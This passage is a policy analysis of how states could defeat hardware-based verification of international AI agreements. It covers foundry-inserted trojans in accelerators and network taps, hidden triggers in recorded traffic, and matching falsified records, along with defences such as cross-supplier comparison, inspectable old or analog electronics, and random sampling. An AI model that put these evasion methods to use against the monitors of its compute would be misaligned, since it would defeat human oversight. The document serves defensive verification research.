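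The foundry also has a say in whether outsiders can inspect its work. Flashbots explains that the confidentiality contracts for process design kits extend to the layout files that designers make with them, so a chip company without its own factory cannot publish its layout. Inspectors need that file to look for fabrication-stage trojans. An agreement would therefore need the consent of both the foundry and the designer, or a law that overrode the contract.

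After fabrication, a chip goes through packaging, testing and delivery, and Flashbots estimates that up to ten parties may have access to it on the way. NVIDIA lists Hon Hai, Wistron and Fabrinet among the contractors that assemble, test and package its final products. These firms handle the boards as well as the chips.

### Production moves to the United States

TSMC's first plant in Arizona began volume production of 4 nm chips in late 2024. TSMC calls this process an enhanced version of its 5 nm process, so the plant can make current accelerators. TrendForce, citing Taiwan's Mirror Media, reports that NVIDIA, Apple, Google and Microsoft have booked all of the plant's capacity.

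TSMC has committed $165 billion to the United States and plans six advanced wafer plants in Arizona, according to Manufacturing Dive. On the October call, it said that the second plant was installing its machines and would start production in the third quarter of 2027, earlier than planned. The third should receive machines in September 2027, and TSMC has begun preparing the site of the fourth, according to *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (Chen, 2026). The company is also studying sites in Texas. It has discussed using capacity at Terafab, Elon Musk's factory project, but insists on operating any plant it takes part in.

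However, Taiwan will remain the centre of production for years. Zhang reports that TSMC intends to build 13 advanced chip and packaging plants there over the next few years, and five or six abroad.

Packaging is moving to the United States more slowly than wafer fabrication. TSMC plans two advanced packaging plants of its own there, and in the meantime it has turned to Amkor, an American packaging company that is building a campus in Arizona. In June, Amkor (2026) announced a ten-year agreement for TSMC to buy advanced packaging and testing at that campus. In September, Amkor increased the campus's planned cleanroom space from 33,000 to about 93,000 square metres and raised the investment to about $12 billion.

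Amkor's chief executive said the company's partnership with TSMC would give customers a complete American supply chain, from the silicon to the tested package (Reiser, 2026, *Amkor Stock Rises on Taiwan Semiconductor Partnership*). He seems to have left out memory, which has three suppliers, two of them South Korean. The partnership would still put a second company in charge of packaging some of TSMC's chips. A packager with no stake in the foundry's secrets might notice something the foundry wanted to hide, though it would be looking at finished dies and not at their circuits.

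Whether these moves make the chips more trustworthy depends on who is judging. An Arizona plant is out of reach of a Chinese blockade or invasion of Taiwan, and American officials can visit it easily. From Beijing's perspective, it puts the world's most important foundry further under American law. Some chips bound for China must already be inspected in the United States. In February 2026 the US government licensed NVIDIA to sell small numbers of its H200 accelerators to particular Chinese customers on that condition. According to NVIDIA's annual report, the company had recorded no revenue under the licence, and it was unclear whether China would let the chips in.

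## Would one compromised factory defeat both the accelerators and the monitors?

A state that controlled a leading-edge foundry could probably defeat the on-chip checks in accelerators made there. With a good deal more work, it might also defeat network taps whose chips came from the same foundry. Monitoring with power sensors made elsewhere would probably still work, unless the Verifier analysed the readings on the same kind of accelerator. A state whose companies design the chips would have little use for a corrupt foundry, because it could tamper with as many chips through those companies with less effort.

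### The argument for yes

TSMC makes nearly all the leading American accelerators and many of the fast chips that a network tap would need. Harack and colleagues say there is no known way to check a finished advanced chip without destroying it, or to prove that two such chips are identical, so finding one chip clean does not guarantee that the next one is. A trojan in the accelerator could therefore sign false reports while another in the tap omitted the forbidden traffic from its records, so that each device would seem to confirm the other.

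Ansari considers a backdoor inserted during design, fabrication or packaging the more serious threat from a state, because it can affect a whole production run. A well-equipped laboratory can open a finished chip and edit its circuits, but doing this to thousands of chips would be implausibly expensive.

The number of altered devices a cheater needs depends on the violation. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part III*, expect that breaking rules on AI development would take many. Deploying or fine-tuning a model against the rules might take only a few, and smuggling a powerful model out of the protected system might take only one. A state could tamper with a few devices by hand, so a corrupt foundry is most useful for a large, secret training run.

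A cheating Prover also doesn't have to defeat everything each layer does. Baker and colleagues point out that it will choose whichever part of the checking is least likely to expose it. To hide a training run inside a known data centre, it has to get past the on-chip records, the taps and the power sensors, but not the search for secret data centres.

### Each chip needs its own trojan

An attacker in a shared foundry has access to many designs, but altering the accelerator's masks doesn't change the tap's. The attacker has to understand both circuits, fit a Trojan into each and get both products through the factory's tests. Different teams may handle the two products, perhaps at different plants. The attacker would have to repeat the work for new versions of either chip.

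If both chips contain the same licensed circuit block or the same cells from the foundry's library, an attacker could save effort by reusing knowledge of the shared part. The attacker could even alter the library itself, but at a greater risk of discovery.

Using one foundry also creates a risk for the cheater. If inspectors found a trojan in either a network tap or an accelerator, they would have good reason to open other devices with chips from the same foundry.

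### Which chips will become monitors?

If the Verifier orders a purpose-built monitoring chip, the foundry can probably tell what it is for from the customer's name and the layout. A programmable chip is harder to sabotage. The Verifier loads the tap's design after buying the chip, so the foundry cannot know which wires will carry the recorded traffic. It may also not know which of many identical chips will go to inspectors.

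However, some parts of a programmable chip are fixed, such as the receivers for high-speed data. A trojan in these parts could affect any design that used them. To reach the Verifier's chips, the foundry would have to put the trojan in every customer's chips or learn which batch the Verifier would buy.

Aarne and Petrie propose making that second option much harder by distributing devices to customers at random, so that an attacker couldn't count on buying an altered batch. They would also send chips from each production line to randomly chosen test sites. An attacker would have to tamper with several machines while the foundry's overseers watched, alter particular batches, rig the random assignment so that those batches reached a corrupt test site, and hope the final inspection missed the change. Aarne and Petrie think this would be harder than attacking the devices in some other way, and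 they are probably right about selective attacks.

Random distribution does not help if the foundry alters the whole run. The Verifier then depends on the final inspection, which would cover about one device in 1,000. Inspectors would have a 63% chance of picking at least one altered device if there were 1,000 of them, but only an 18% chance if there were 200, and they would still have to recognise the trojan. That sampling rate is too low for a few hundred taps, though it might suit a large fleet of accelerators.

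### Turning the trojans on

Baker and colleagues suggest keeping monitoring devices off the internet to reassure the Prover, since the Verifier then cannot easily receive data from the devices or send a command to many of them at once. This would also stop most outsiders from triggering a trojan remotely.

Having to send a trigger to the monitor would do little to stop a cheating Prover, because a monitor has to take in signals from whatever it monitors. The Prover could hide a trigger in the traffic that a tap records, or vary the accelerators' workload so that a power sensor records a particular pattern of rises and falls. Even the trusted cluster, which the Verifier runs and physically secures, has to accept the Prover's code and data. Sending the trigger is probably the easiest step in the attack for a Prover working with the foundry.

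### Making the false records agree

Suppose a data centre declares that it spent a month answering customers' questions, when it actually spent a third of that time training a forbidden model. Besides the excess energy use, Baker and colleagues list two signs that might expose this: the declared work would look needlessly slow, and the detailed pattern of the chips' power use might not match that work. The taps would also record traffic that the declaration did not explain.

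A compromised factory would also make the accelerators' own records suspect. In one scheme that Baker and colleagues outline, each chip signs a certificate for the work it does and keeps a count of its certificates in secure storage, so that the Prover cannot delete one unnoticed.

Leaving work out of the records would be simpler for the cheater than inventing records for the missing third of the month, because invented results would probably not match when the Verifier re-ran samples of the work. The trojans in the accelerator and the tap could both ignore any job that carried a secret marker. Both records would then describe the declared work accurately and omit the same jobs, so they would agree without the chips having to communicate.

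The power readings would still be too high. The Prover could also alter the sensors, or blame the excess on badly tuned software. Accelerators vary so much in efficiency that this excuse might work for a small hidden job, but it would be much less plausible for one that took a third of the month.

It is hard to say how convincing the false records would need to be. According to Baker and colleagues, determining from tap records whether a cluster ran only the declared work is an unsolved problem. An uncompromised tap might therefore miss some violations, and a cheater might not need to alter it.

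### The chips that analyse the evidence

Both off-chip layers may depend on the trusted clusters to analyse their data and re-run declared work. If those clusters contain the Prover's type of accelerator, a trojan in that accelerator could undermine all three technical layers without anyone tampering with a tap or sensor. When the Verifier re-ran declared work, the trojan could return the result the Prover had declared instead of the one the chip had calculated.

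Running a converted version of the Prover's code on other hardware would limit what the trojan could do, because it could not return anything very different from the correct answer. The Verifier could also simulate the Prover's chip on hardware it trusted. One of Baker and colleagues' interviewees warned that this takes about 10,000 times as much computation as running the real chip, so the Verifier could check only very small pieces of work.

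These shared chips are the main weakness in Baker and colleagues' claim that the six layers are "largely independent". The claim fairly describes what a careful Verifier could build, with taps from one supplier, sensors from another and trusted clusters that did not rely on the Prover's type of chip. It is less accurate for a Verifier that simply bought the fastest hardware, because the accelerators, the taps' chips and the trusted clusters' processors might all come from TSMC.

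The three personnel layers are not independent of one another either. Whistleblower programmes and interviews rely on much the same employees, so the Prover can weaken both by confining a violation to a few loyal people. This also makes the work of foreign intelligence agencies harder.

### Four possible cheaters

People could expose the forbidden AI work or the tampering that hides it. Baker and colleagues count 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 to Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 to Google DeepMind's Gemini. These lists probably leave out many others who might notice a violation, such as data centre technicians and suppliers' staff. But AI now writes most of the code at the leading laboratories, so a future violation may need fewer people.

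Researchers disagree about how much to expect from these people. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* rates whistleblower programmes and interviews as likely to be effective, including for claims about chip production. Harack and colleagues are much more pessimistic when a state's security is at stake, because the Prover can choose who learns of a violation and threaten them or their families. They expect whistleblowing to work in fairly open fields, such as academic research in open societies, but not in secret government projects. Corrupting a foundry would be a secret government project, so their view seems more plausible here, at least when the foundry is on the cheater's own territory.

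The table gives a judgement of how each cheater would fare against Baker and colleagues' layers. "Falls" means the cheater could probably defeat the layer if the Verifier took no special precautions.

| Cheater | On-chip layer | Network taps | Analog sensors | Personnel layers that remain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A state hosting the foundry | Falls | May fall if the foundry makes their chips | Remain if made elsewhere | Foreign intelligence, and the other two if the state is fairly open |
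| A state making its own accelerators | Falls | Remain if made elsewhere | Remain, but false chip specifications could mislead the analysis | Mainly foreign intelligence in a closed state |
| A state with insiders in a third country's foundry | May fall | Probably remain | Remain if made elsewhere | All three, if they cover the foundry's staff |
| A state whose firms design the chips | Falls | May fall if the same firms design their chips | Remain, but false chip specifications could mislead the analysis | All three in an open society, though a few people might be enough to plant the flaw |

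A state that hosts the foundry has power over its management, so it is in the best position to alter several products. It could also cheat more simply by having the foundry make extra accelerators that appear in no record and installing them in a hidden data centre, which would have no taps or power sensors to detect them.

To find hidden data centres, Baker and colleagues would track accelerators from the factory onwards, or build chips and servers that block forbidden work. The government hosting the foundry could defeat either method, by falsifying the first entry in the tracking records or by leaving the locking circuits out of chips made in secret. Aarne and Petrie would therefore also have inspectors visit foundries at random to look for unregistered production. Making unregistered chips may well be a better way for a host government to cheat than inserting a trojan.

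Foreign intelligence agencies could still look for the hidden site. Foundry employees might report what they saw, but a whistleblower programme would have to work on the cheater's own territory.

A state that makes its own accelerators can control the design, the fabrication and the loading of the secret keys. It could build the dishonest behaviour into the design from the start, so it wouldn't need a fabrication-stage trojan. China, with Huawei's accelerators, comes closest to this case.

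The off-chip layers suit this case well, because the Verifier can buy its monitors from suppliers that the Prover does not control. The Prover's best response may be to misstate what its accelerators can do. Baker and colleagues warn that an untrusted designer might publish false performance figures. Suppose a chip performs 150 units of work a second and its maker declares 100. A Verifier that believes the declared figure will overlook a third of the chip's work when it runs at full speed. The power sensors would measure the energy correctly, but the Verifier would underestimate how much computing that energy had powered.

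The Verifier could catch a large lie by comparing the chip with similar ones, or by taking samples apart to work out their speed. Harack and colleagues' doubts about whistleblowers and interviews apply most strongly here. That leaves national intelligence, which Baker and colleagues note may succeed without the Prover's cooperation.

A cheating state has no power over the management of a foundry in a third country, so it would have to rely on recruited insiders. One insider might be enough to alter one layout, but attacking both the accelerators and the taps would probably take more. The accelerator is the more likely target because it is easy to identify and the Prover will own thousands of copies.

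Both off-chip layers therefore still work if the trusted clusters do not rely on the same accelerators. The personnel layers are also strongest here, because the foundry's staff live outside the Prover's control. However, a whistleblower programme that covered only the Prover's AI companies would not reach those staff, so the agreement would have to cover workers in a country that might not be a party to it.

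Some states, such as the United States, have firms that design the chips. Comparing a chip with its layout file would not expose a trojan that the designer had added. The designer may not need a trojan, because it can normally sign firmware updates and could use an update to change what the accelerators report. Baker and colleagues propose revoking the designer's signing keys to prevent this.

Some American companies, such as AMD and NVIDIA, design both accelerators and chips that a monitor might use. A cheating government with help from one such company could attack the on-chip layer and perhaps the taps without involving a foundry.

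Aarne and Petrie mention long-standing suspicions that the NSA deliberately introduced subtle weaknesses into two American encryption standards, DES and Dual_EC_DRBG. They think such flaws might be even harder to spot in a device's physical defences. An employee in an open society might expose such a plot, but a subtle flaw may take only a few people to introduce and can pass for a mistake.

By this reasoning, neither the United States nor China would usually need to corrupt a foundry to defeat the on-chip layer in accelerators designed by its own companies. China might need to do so in data centres that used American accelerators. It would then probably be the third kind of cheater, relying on insiders abroad.

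### When the Prover distrusts the monitor

The Verifier could also cheat by supplying a monitoring device with a trojan that copies the Prover's models or shuts down its data centre. A Prover that feared this could refuse to install the device, and the agreement would lose a layer of verification even if nobody had tampered with it.

Baker and colleagues acknowledge that taps and sensors could hide functions for espionage or sabotage. A sensor might leak secrets even if nobody had tampered with it. Harack and colleagues cite work showing that measuring an accelerator's power use 1,000 times a second can reveal data it is processing, even when the data is encrypted against outsiders. They think averaged readings would not pose the same danger.

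A trojan that spies has to get its information out of the building, and the Prover can limit how much data leaves. If the Prover knows which tests the Verifier is running, it may be able to predict some of the output and check the rest more closely. These precautions would do less against sabotage, because a trojan with a timer needs no outside connection.

The harm also depends on what the device does. A tap that only listens would have few ways to disrupt the data centre, but some versions of the proposed guarantee processor could stop the accelerator from working. Aarne and Petrie considered having two rival blocs each build the protection for the other's chips. They thought this might work for the tamper-proof enclosure but not for the guarantee processor, because one bloc could leave a flaw in the licensing system and later use it to restrict the other's accelerators. Ansari expects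 many chip-importing states to reject any remote shutdown system that gives a few producers this power.

The main answer to a compromised factory is to give the Verifier more control over the monitor's supplier, but the Prover then has less reason to trust the device. An American-made tap, for example, might ease Washington's worries about Chinese influence over a foundry but make Beijing distrust the tap.

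A refusal would also be hard to interpret. Baker and colleagues suggest treating a refusal to cooperate as a sign of a violation, as nuclear inspectors can. That works when an honest state has no good reason to refuse. Here an honest Prover and a cheating one could give the same reason, and both could cite the pagers that Israel sold to Hezbollah.

Baker and colleagues propose that every party use the same simple, openly published design, and that Provers scan the devices and take some of them apart. This might work well for a power sensor, but it would be much harder for a tap with a leading-edge chip, because the Prover would have the same trouble inspecting the chip that the Verifier has inspecting accelerators.

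### What a shared factory does to the odds

Harack and colleagues multiply a 20% chance of getting past one mechanism by a 5% chance of getting past another to get a 1% chance of getting past both. They note that this holds only if the two are independent.

If two layers each fail 5% of the time and their failures are independent, both fail together 0.25% of the time (0.05 × 0.05). If instead a compromised factory shared by both layers accounts for 2 of each layer's 5 percentage points, it defeats both layers 2% of the time. In the other 98% of cases, each layer fails independently about 3.06% of the time, since 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.0306 is about 0.05. Both layers then fail together about 2.1% of the time (0.02 + 0.98 × 0.0306²), roughly eight times as often as in the independent case, even though each layer still fails 5% of the time overall.

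| Percentage points of each layer's 5% that come from the shared factory | Chance that both layers fail |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25% |
| 0.2 | 0.43% |
| 1 | 1.2% |
| 2 | 2.1% |
| 5 | 5% |

All these inputs are assumed. Nobody has measured how often an on-chip check or a network tap would fail against a determined state, or how much of that failure would come from a shared factory. The 2 points could come from a 10% chance that the state controls the factory and a 20% chance that it then succeeds at every later step. Someone who thinks the separate trojans, the triggers and the matching records are harder than that would choose a lower row of the table, nearer to 0.2.

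Adding power sensors made elsewhere as a third layer would cut the chance of every layer failing from 2.1% to about 0.1%, if the sensors also failed 5% of the time, independently of the other two. If the sensors came from the same factory and could fail for the same reason, the chance would stay at about 2%.

These percentages describe the Verifier's uncertainty, not the cheater's. A state that controlled the factory would know that it did, and could test the trojans on its own accelerators before relying on them. If they worked, it would expect to get past both layers nearly every time, so a 98% chance of detection on average would do little to deter it.

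## How can a verifier avoid depending on one factory?

The most promising approach is to use monitoring devices simple enough for both sides to inspect, and to check important results on chips from a second supplier. Simple devices would work well as power sensors, but network taps need much faster chips, which are harder to inspect, and the trusted clusters that re-run a Prover's work need even faster ones. Physicists have built simple, inspectable instruments for checking nuclear warheads, but nobody appears to have built the equivalent for AI data centres.

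### Why a trusted foundry reassures only its owner

Baker and colleagues suggest that a Verifier could use a designer and foundry it already trusts, and mention the Pentagon's Trusted Foundry Program as a possible example. That might satisfy an American Verifier but not a Chinese Prover, because the Pentagon vets for foreign influence, not American influence.

Nuclear inspectors have long had the same problem. *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons* (Kütt and Glaser, 2019) describes two requirements for their equipment, certification and authentication. Certification must assure the host, which owns the warhead, that the equipment will not leak its secrets. Authentication must assure the inspectors that the equipment reports true measurements and has no hidden switch that would let the host change the result. In an AI agreement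 the Prover is the host, so a foundry that the Verifier trusts makes authentication easier and certification harder.

The table lists measures that rivals could share, with a judgement of which cheater each would stop.

| Measure | Whom it would stop | Main cost | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitors from the Verifier's own suppliers | A Prover with influence over the usual foundry | The Prover has more reason to fear spying | Proposed for AI |
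| The same computation on chips from different suppliers | A state that controls only one of the suppliers | Extra devices, and rules for handling mismatches | Proposed for AI |
| Simple shared designs, with some devices taken apart | Either side, if the parts are large enough to inspect | Spare devices and published designs | Prototypes for warhead checks |
| Very old or non-digital electronics | Almost any foundry, and a spying Verifier | Far too slow for network taps | Built for warhead checks |
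| Programmable chips | A foundry that cannot tell which chips inspectors will use | Less speed and more power than a fixed chip | On sale, but only proposed as a defence for AI monitors |
| Neutral inspectors at the foundry | A host state that lets them in, and insiders | Very high, including access to trade secrets | Proposed |

Work on complete systems is also at an early stage. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Cankaya sketches equipment that rival states could add to existing data centres and asks engineers and policy specialists to point out mistakes in the draft.

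### Comparing chips from different suppliers

Baker and colleagues suggest running the same computation on devices from different suppliers. This should work particularly well for network taps that hash traffic, because working taps compute the same hash from the same data. Suppose a splitter sends the signal on a cable to two taps, one with a chip from TSMC and one with a chip from Intel. If a trojan makes the first tap leave forbidden traffic out of its hash, the two hashes will differ. To hide the traffic, a cheating state would have to corrupt both suppliers and make both trojans leave out exactly the same data.

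A mismatch doesn't show which tap is wrong, and a transmission error could also cause one. The two sides would need to agree in advance how many mismatches to tolerate and when to open the devices. A third tap from another supplier would help identify the faulty tap.

Comparing results from AI accelerators is less exact, because different accelerator models give slightly different results and a trojan could hide small changes among those differences. Larger changes are easier to catch. If a trojan falsified 50 results and the Verifier re-ran a random 5% of all results on another supplier's chips, it would have about a 92% chance of re-running at least one of the false ones.

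Baker and colleagues also point out that a Verifier running the Prover's type of accelerator in its own cluster can still use processors and network chips from suppliers it trusts. If researchers found a flaw in the accelerator, the Verifier could order a small batch of corrected chips for the cluster, which would cost much less than replacing the Prover's whole fleet.

Comparing results across suppliers exposes only trojans that change a result, so it would miss one that leaks a key by radio. It also depends on the suppliers being independent, which shared circuit blocks or collusion could undermine. Still, it is well suited to stopping a state that hosts one foundry or has recruited an insider there, because neither gives the state power over the second supplier.

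In differential fuzz testing, a related technique from software security, a tester feeds many unusual inputs to two systems that should behave alike and looks for differences. *Differential fuzz testing to detect tampering in sensor systems* (2024) applies it to arms control equipment.

The cost of duplicating devices depends on how many the agreement needs. Baker and colleagues think precise checks might need a tap or sensor for every accelerator, which means millions of devices. Duplicating all of them would be a large industrial project. With one device per server rack, the Verifier would have to accept larger errors but could afford to duplicate a larger share of the devices.

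### What arms control has tried

Under their arms control treaties, the United States and the Soviet Union, and later Russia, mostly verified cuts in missiles and bombers rather than warheads. Kowitt, Moore and colleagues (2026) explain in *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier* that this was partly because it is difficult to check a warhead without revealing its design. The last of these treaties, New START, expired in February 2026.

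Since the early 1990s, researchers have worked on information barriers, which are measuring systems that record a warhead's radiation, analyse the data internally and display only whether the object passed. Most designs used ordinary computers. One, built for a joint project of Russia, the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency, needed five, and a later American design ran Windows XP. The UK-Norway Initiative, which began in 2007, was the first such project to include a country without nuclear weapons. It published its hardware plans and software.

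Kütt and Glaser concluded that in about thirty years no system had satisfied both host and inspector, essentially because neither could trust the electronics. Kowitt and colleagues write that these systems are likely to contain chips with millions of components about 50 nm across, too small for X-rays to resolve, and that current inspection techniques cannot confirm that such a chip has no hidden logic. The 2023 blind trial suggests that this is too pessimistic, although its method can check only samples, not the chips inspectors will actually use.

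Baker and colleagues propose simple monitors with published designs, which Provers could take apart. Both sides would also watch the devices being made and assembled, and the Verifier would put them in enclosures that show signs of tampering and regularly inspect some of those enclosures. Baker and colleagues note that hosts have continuously accompanied nuclear inspectors for decades, which would work here too.

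Picking devices at random would strengthen this considerably. Suppose the Verifier brings 20 identical sensors to a data centre. The two sides draw one at random to install, and the Prover takes ten of the others apart. If the Verifier has rigged one of the 20, it has a 5% chance of getting that one installed and a 50% chance of the Prover opening it. Rigging more doesn't help, because with three rigged sensors the chance of getting one installed without the Prover opening another falls to about 3%. The Verifier could open some of the remaining nine to check that nobody had altered them on the way.

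Drawing devices at random does not protect against a trojan that the people opening them cannot recognise. If a foundry had put the same invisible trojan in all 20, it would not matter which ones were drawn. The method therefore works best when the parts are large.

Template-based warhead checks, which compare each warhead with a reference object, use a similar random choice. Inspectors can gain confidence in the reference by taking it from a randomly chosen deployed weapon.

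The device could also create its signing key after the draw. Flashbots recommends generating keys inside the chip from electrical noise, because a company that loads a key from outside can keep a copy. If the chip makes its key only on delivery, nobody who handled it earlier could have stolen the key. This would be cheap, though a foundry could still rig the noise source to make the key predictable.

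Taking apart ten power sensors would cost little, but ten taps with modern chips would cost more because each chip needs delayering and imaging. Baker and colleagues suggest saving time by preparing several copies of the chip at once, each stripped down to a different layer, but this needs more microscopes and destroys more chips.

### A detector built on a 1970s processor

Kütt and Glaser tried to avoid the problem by building their prototype with an old processor, the MOS 6502, in an Apple IIe home computer. Both were made in the early 1980s. Engineers designed the 6502 in the 1970s, long before anyone had specified an information barrier, so it is implausible that somebody planted a flaw in it to defeat one. The 6502 is also thousands of times less capable than a modern chip, which leaves little room for complicated hidden functions.

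The 6502 has 4,237 transistors, and its features are about 8 micrometres across, nearly 300 times the size of those on a 28 nm chip. It may be the best understood processor. Its original design files are not available, but enthusiasts photographed the die and reconstructed the complete circuit. Another project used the reconstruction to build a large working replica from individual transistors. An inspector could compare a sample chip with the published reconstruction.

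The detector works as follows.

1. A gamma ray strikes a sodium iodide crystal, which gives off a flash of light. A sensor turns the flash into a voltage pulse whose height depends on the ray's energy.
2. A custom circuit card in the Apple measures the height of the pulse and converts it to a number. This takes about 50 microseconds.
3. The 6502 adds the event to one of 256 energy channels. It stops after 262,144 events, which takes a little over two minutes at 2,000 events a second.
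4. The program finds a peak of known energy, which comes from slightly radioactive welding rods around the crystal, and uses it to correct the scale.
5. It merges the channels into 12 wide bins and compares them with a template recorded from a trusted reference object.

The comparison uses a standard statistic, χ² = Σ (Mᵢ − Tᵢ)² / Tᵢ, summed over the 12 bins, where Mᵢ is the inspected object's count in bin i and Tᵢ is the template's. If the template had 20,000 counts in a bin and the object had 20,600, that bin would add 18 to the total. Random variation would typically add only 1 or 2. The two sides would negotiate the highest acceptable total beforehand.

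Kütt and Glaser tested the prototype with small laboratory sources of sodium-22 and caesium-137. It performed essentially the same as a modern commercial detector and could detect subtle differences between objects in two to three minutes. They tested it on a mock-up, so it has not yet been used with a host who has a real warhead to protect.

The argument from age is stronger for the processor than for the rest of the device, because the two circuit cards are new. One contains a commercial power supply module, which Kütt and Glaser say they could replace with separate parts. The other contains the chip that converts each pulse to a number, and a trojan there could falsify the measurements before the 6502 received them. Factories still make the 6502, so a cheat could put a doctored new chip in an old-looking package. Inspectors could probably catch this with an ordinary microscope, because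 the 6502's features are large.

### Could old or simple chips watch a data centre?

An old processor could probably run a power sensor. The Apple-based detector can handle up to almost 20,000 events a second, and recording a rack's power use 1,000 times a second would take about a twentieth of that capacity. The Prover would prefer averages over longer periods anyway, since they reveal less about its data. The chip's limited capacity also helps protect the Prover's secrets, because it can't store or send much of them.

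Reporting the readings is harder, because the 6502 would be slow at producing digital signatures and has no protected place to keep a key. Inspectors might have to collect sealed records in person or use a separate security chip, which they would then have to trust.

A verifier may be able to do without a processor. Kowitt and colleagues built an information barrier from about 500 ordinary parts, such as resistors, capacitors and single transistors, with no software or programmable chips. It counts neutrons that have passed through an object and shows the total on a row of lights. Uranium-235 and uranium-238 absorb neutrons of different energies, and slower neutrons arrive later, so the circuit counts only those that arrive within agreed time windows. In tests at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, it distinguished highly enriched uranium from depleted uranium.

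Only 15 of the parts handle the raw signal, so a host worried about leaks can concentrate on those. Inspectors can X-ray the parts, test them or cut them open. Kowitt and colleagues concede that someone could still substitute a malicious part during manufacture or shipping. They have not worked out a procedure for certifying the device, and their approach does not yet cover the detector, power supply and cables.

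A similar circuit could record how long a server rack's power use stayed above an agreed limit. That would suit an agreement to shut down a data centre or keep it below a power cap. It would be less useful if the data centre were allowed to run at full power on declared work, because the Verifier would need much more detail to tell one kind of work from another. Inspectors would also have to make sure that no other cable supplied the rack.

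These methods don't work for network taps. A link between servers can carry around 100 gigabytes a second, while the 6502 runs at 1 million cycles a second. Even if a 6502 could process one byte per cycle, which it can't, monitoring the link would take 100,000 of them. A slow chip could examine a tiny sample of the traffic, but a fast chip would have to pick out the sample, and that chip could contain a trojan.

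Chips made today on processes from the 2000s are a compromise. They are far faster than a 6502, and judging by the blind trial, inspectors could check them fairly well. But unlike with old chips, the people making them could know what inspectors wanted them for.

### Programmable chips for fast monitors

Programmable chips could suit fast monitors, because the foundry cannot know what circuit the Verifier will load. Baker and colleagues mention them as possible substitutes for ordinary processors and network chips in a trusted cluster. The Verifier could also rearrange its circuit on every tap, so that a trojan aimed at one part of the chip would affect different logic each time. It could place three copies of the important logic in different areas and compare their outputs.

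If the two sides published the configuration, each could compare the published file's hash with the hash of the file loaded into the device. Buying the chips from ordinary stock, through several distributors, would make it harder for a foundry to target the inspectors with a doctored batch. Programmable chips are slower and use more power than fixed chips made on the same process, but the extra power hardly matters in a tap beside accelerators that each draw hundreds of watts.

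The chip's fixed circuits remain a weakness, especially the one that loads the configuration, because every design relies on it. Waltoft-Olsen and colleagues say that buyers can protect the configuration with encryption, secure boot and control of physical access, but this does not guarantee that the chip itself is free of Trojans. They also think a manufacturer would be very unlikely to change production for one customer's security needs.

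One method uses a programmable chip's own temperature sensors to spot odd behaviour while the chip runs. The software learns what is normal from the same chip, so a trojan that was active from the start would look normal.

Programmable chips are a defence against a corrupt foundry but not against a corrupt chip designer. The disputed backdoor in the ProASIC3 was apparently part of the designer's own circuit, so hiding a tap's purpose from the foundry would not have helped against it.

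Kütt and Glaser's first information barrier, in 2015, used a board with a programmable chip, and they list its unpublished configuration and circuit among the features that made it hard to trust. They then turned to the 6502 processor. They wanted both sides to be able to check the whole device, and hiding the device's purpose from the foundry does not help with that. A verifier should probably use programmable chips only where an inspectable chip would be too slow, and compare chips from two brands.

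### Overseeing the chips that nobody can replace

Some monitors will still need modern chips, and trusted clusters certainly will. Rivals could try to make the production of those chips easier to check. In an April 2026 paper from Oxford, Ilhan and colleagues model the threats from design through manufacturing and identify the attacks with the greatest impact. They find that no single countermeasure is enough, so they propose several layers of protection, with the strictest for the chips whose compromise would do the most damage. They also propose neutral verification authorities and ways to share data while protecting trade secrets, and they hope such checks could work across borders, even between rivals.

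*Out-of-Band Power Side-Channel Detection for Semiconductor Supply Chain Integrity at Scale* (2026) describes a graded inspection system for electronics such as those in drones. Every device gets a quick automated test of its power use, people examine the few that look odd, and fewer still go on to full forensic inspection. The paper notes that small supporting chips often control safety functions but seldom get much scrutiny. Server management controllers are in much the same position. A graded system keeps costs down, but because its first stage looks for unusual devices, it would probably miss a trojan present in all of them. For an AI agreement, it would be safer to also send a random sample for full inspection, including some devices that had passed the first test.

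For the guarantee processor, Aarne and Petrie suggest closer oversight by an international body. Its representatives could lock the manufacturing machines to the agreed design and would have to authorise any change. Cameras would monitor the production line, inspectors would image chips in detail, and security researchers could obtain randomly chosen devices to attack.

These measures could prevent tampering even by a state that hosts the foundry, if it let the representatives in and they understood what they were watching. They would also make tampering much harder for a lone insider. But a commercial foundry with thousands of products could hardly lock its machines to one of them. The agreement would probably need its own production line, and a line for older processes would be much easier to set aside than one for the newest.

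It is also unclear whether rivals could find a neutral body. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* assumes it would be extremely difficult to find a third party that all the major powers trusted to inspect AI work. The prospects may be better for checking whether a chip matches a drawing, because the job is narrower and inspectors from both sides could do it together. Russia and the United States worked with the International Atomic Energy Agency on a system for warhead measurements. They never brought it into use, but the work suggests that rivals will at least develop equipment with such a body.

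The body would also need layout files and detailed chip images, which foundries guard closely. Two recent papers address part of this problem, training software to recognise structures in microscope images. *Overcoming Data Scarcity and Confidentiality in Hardware Assurance via Synthetic Generation* (2026) proposes that the owner of a few real images generate artificial ones. The artificial images would keep the visual features the software needs but heavily distort the circuit, so the owner could share them safely.

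*Potentials and Pitfalls of Applying Federated Learning in Hardware Assurance* (2026) tests another approach, in which several organisations train a model together without exchanging their images. The shared model improved, but when the researchers attacked the system, they could reconstruct sensitive data from the updates participants sent each other. They concluded that the method needs further protection.

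With either method, inspectors still need the layout file to check a particular chip. A neutral laboratory could act as an information barrier by keeping the file on isolated computers and reporting only whether the chip matched. Both sides would then have to trust the laboratory's computers, so it would make sense to run the comparison twice, once on computers supplied by each side.
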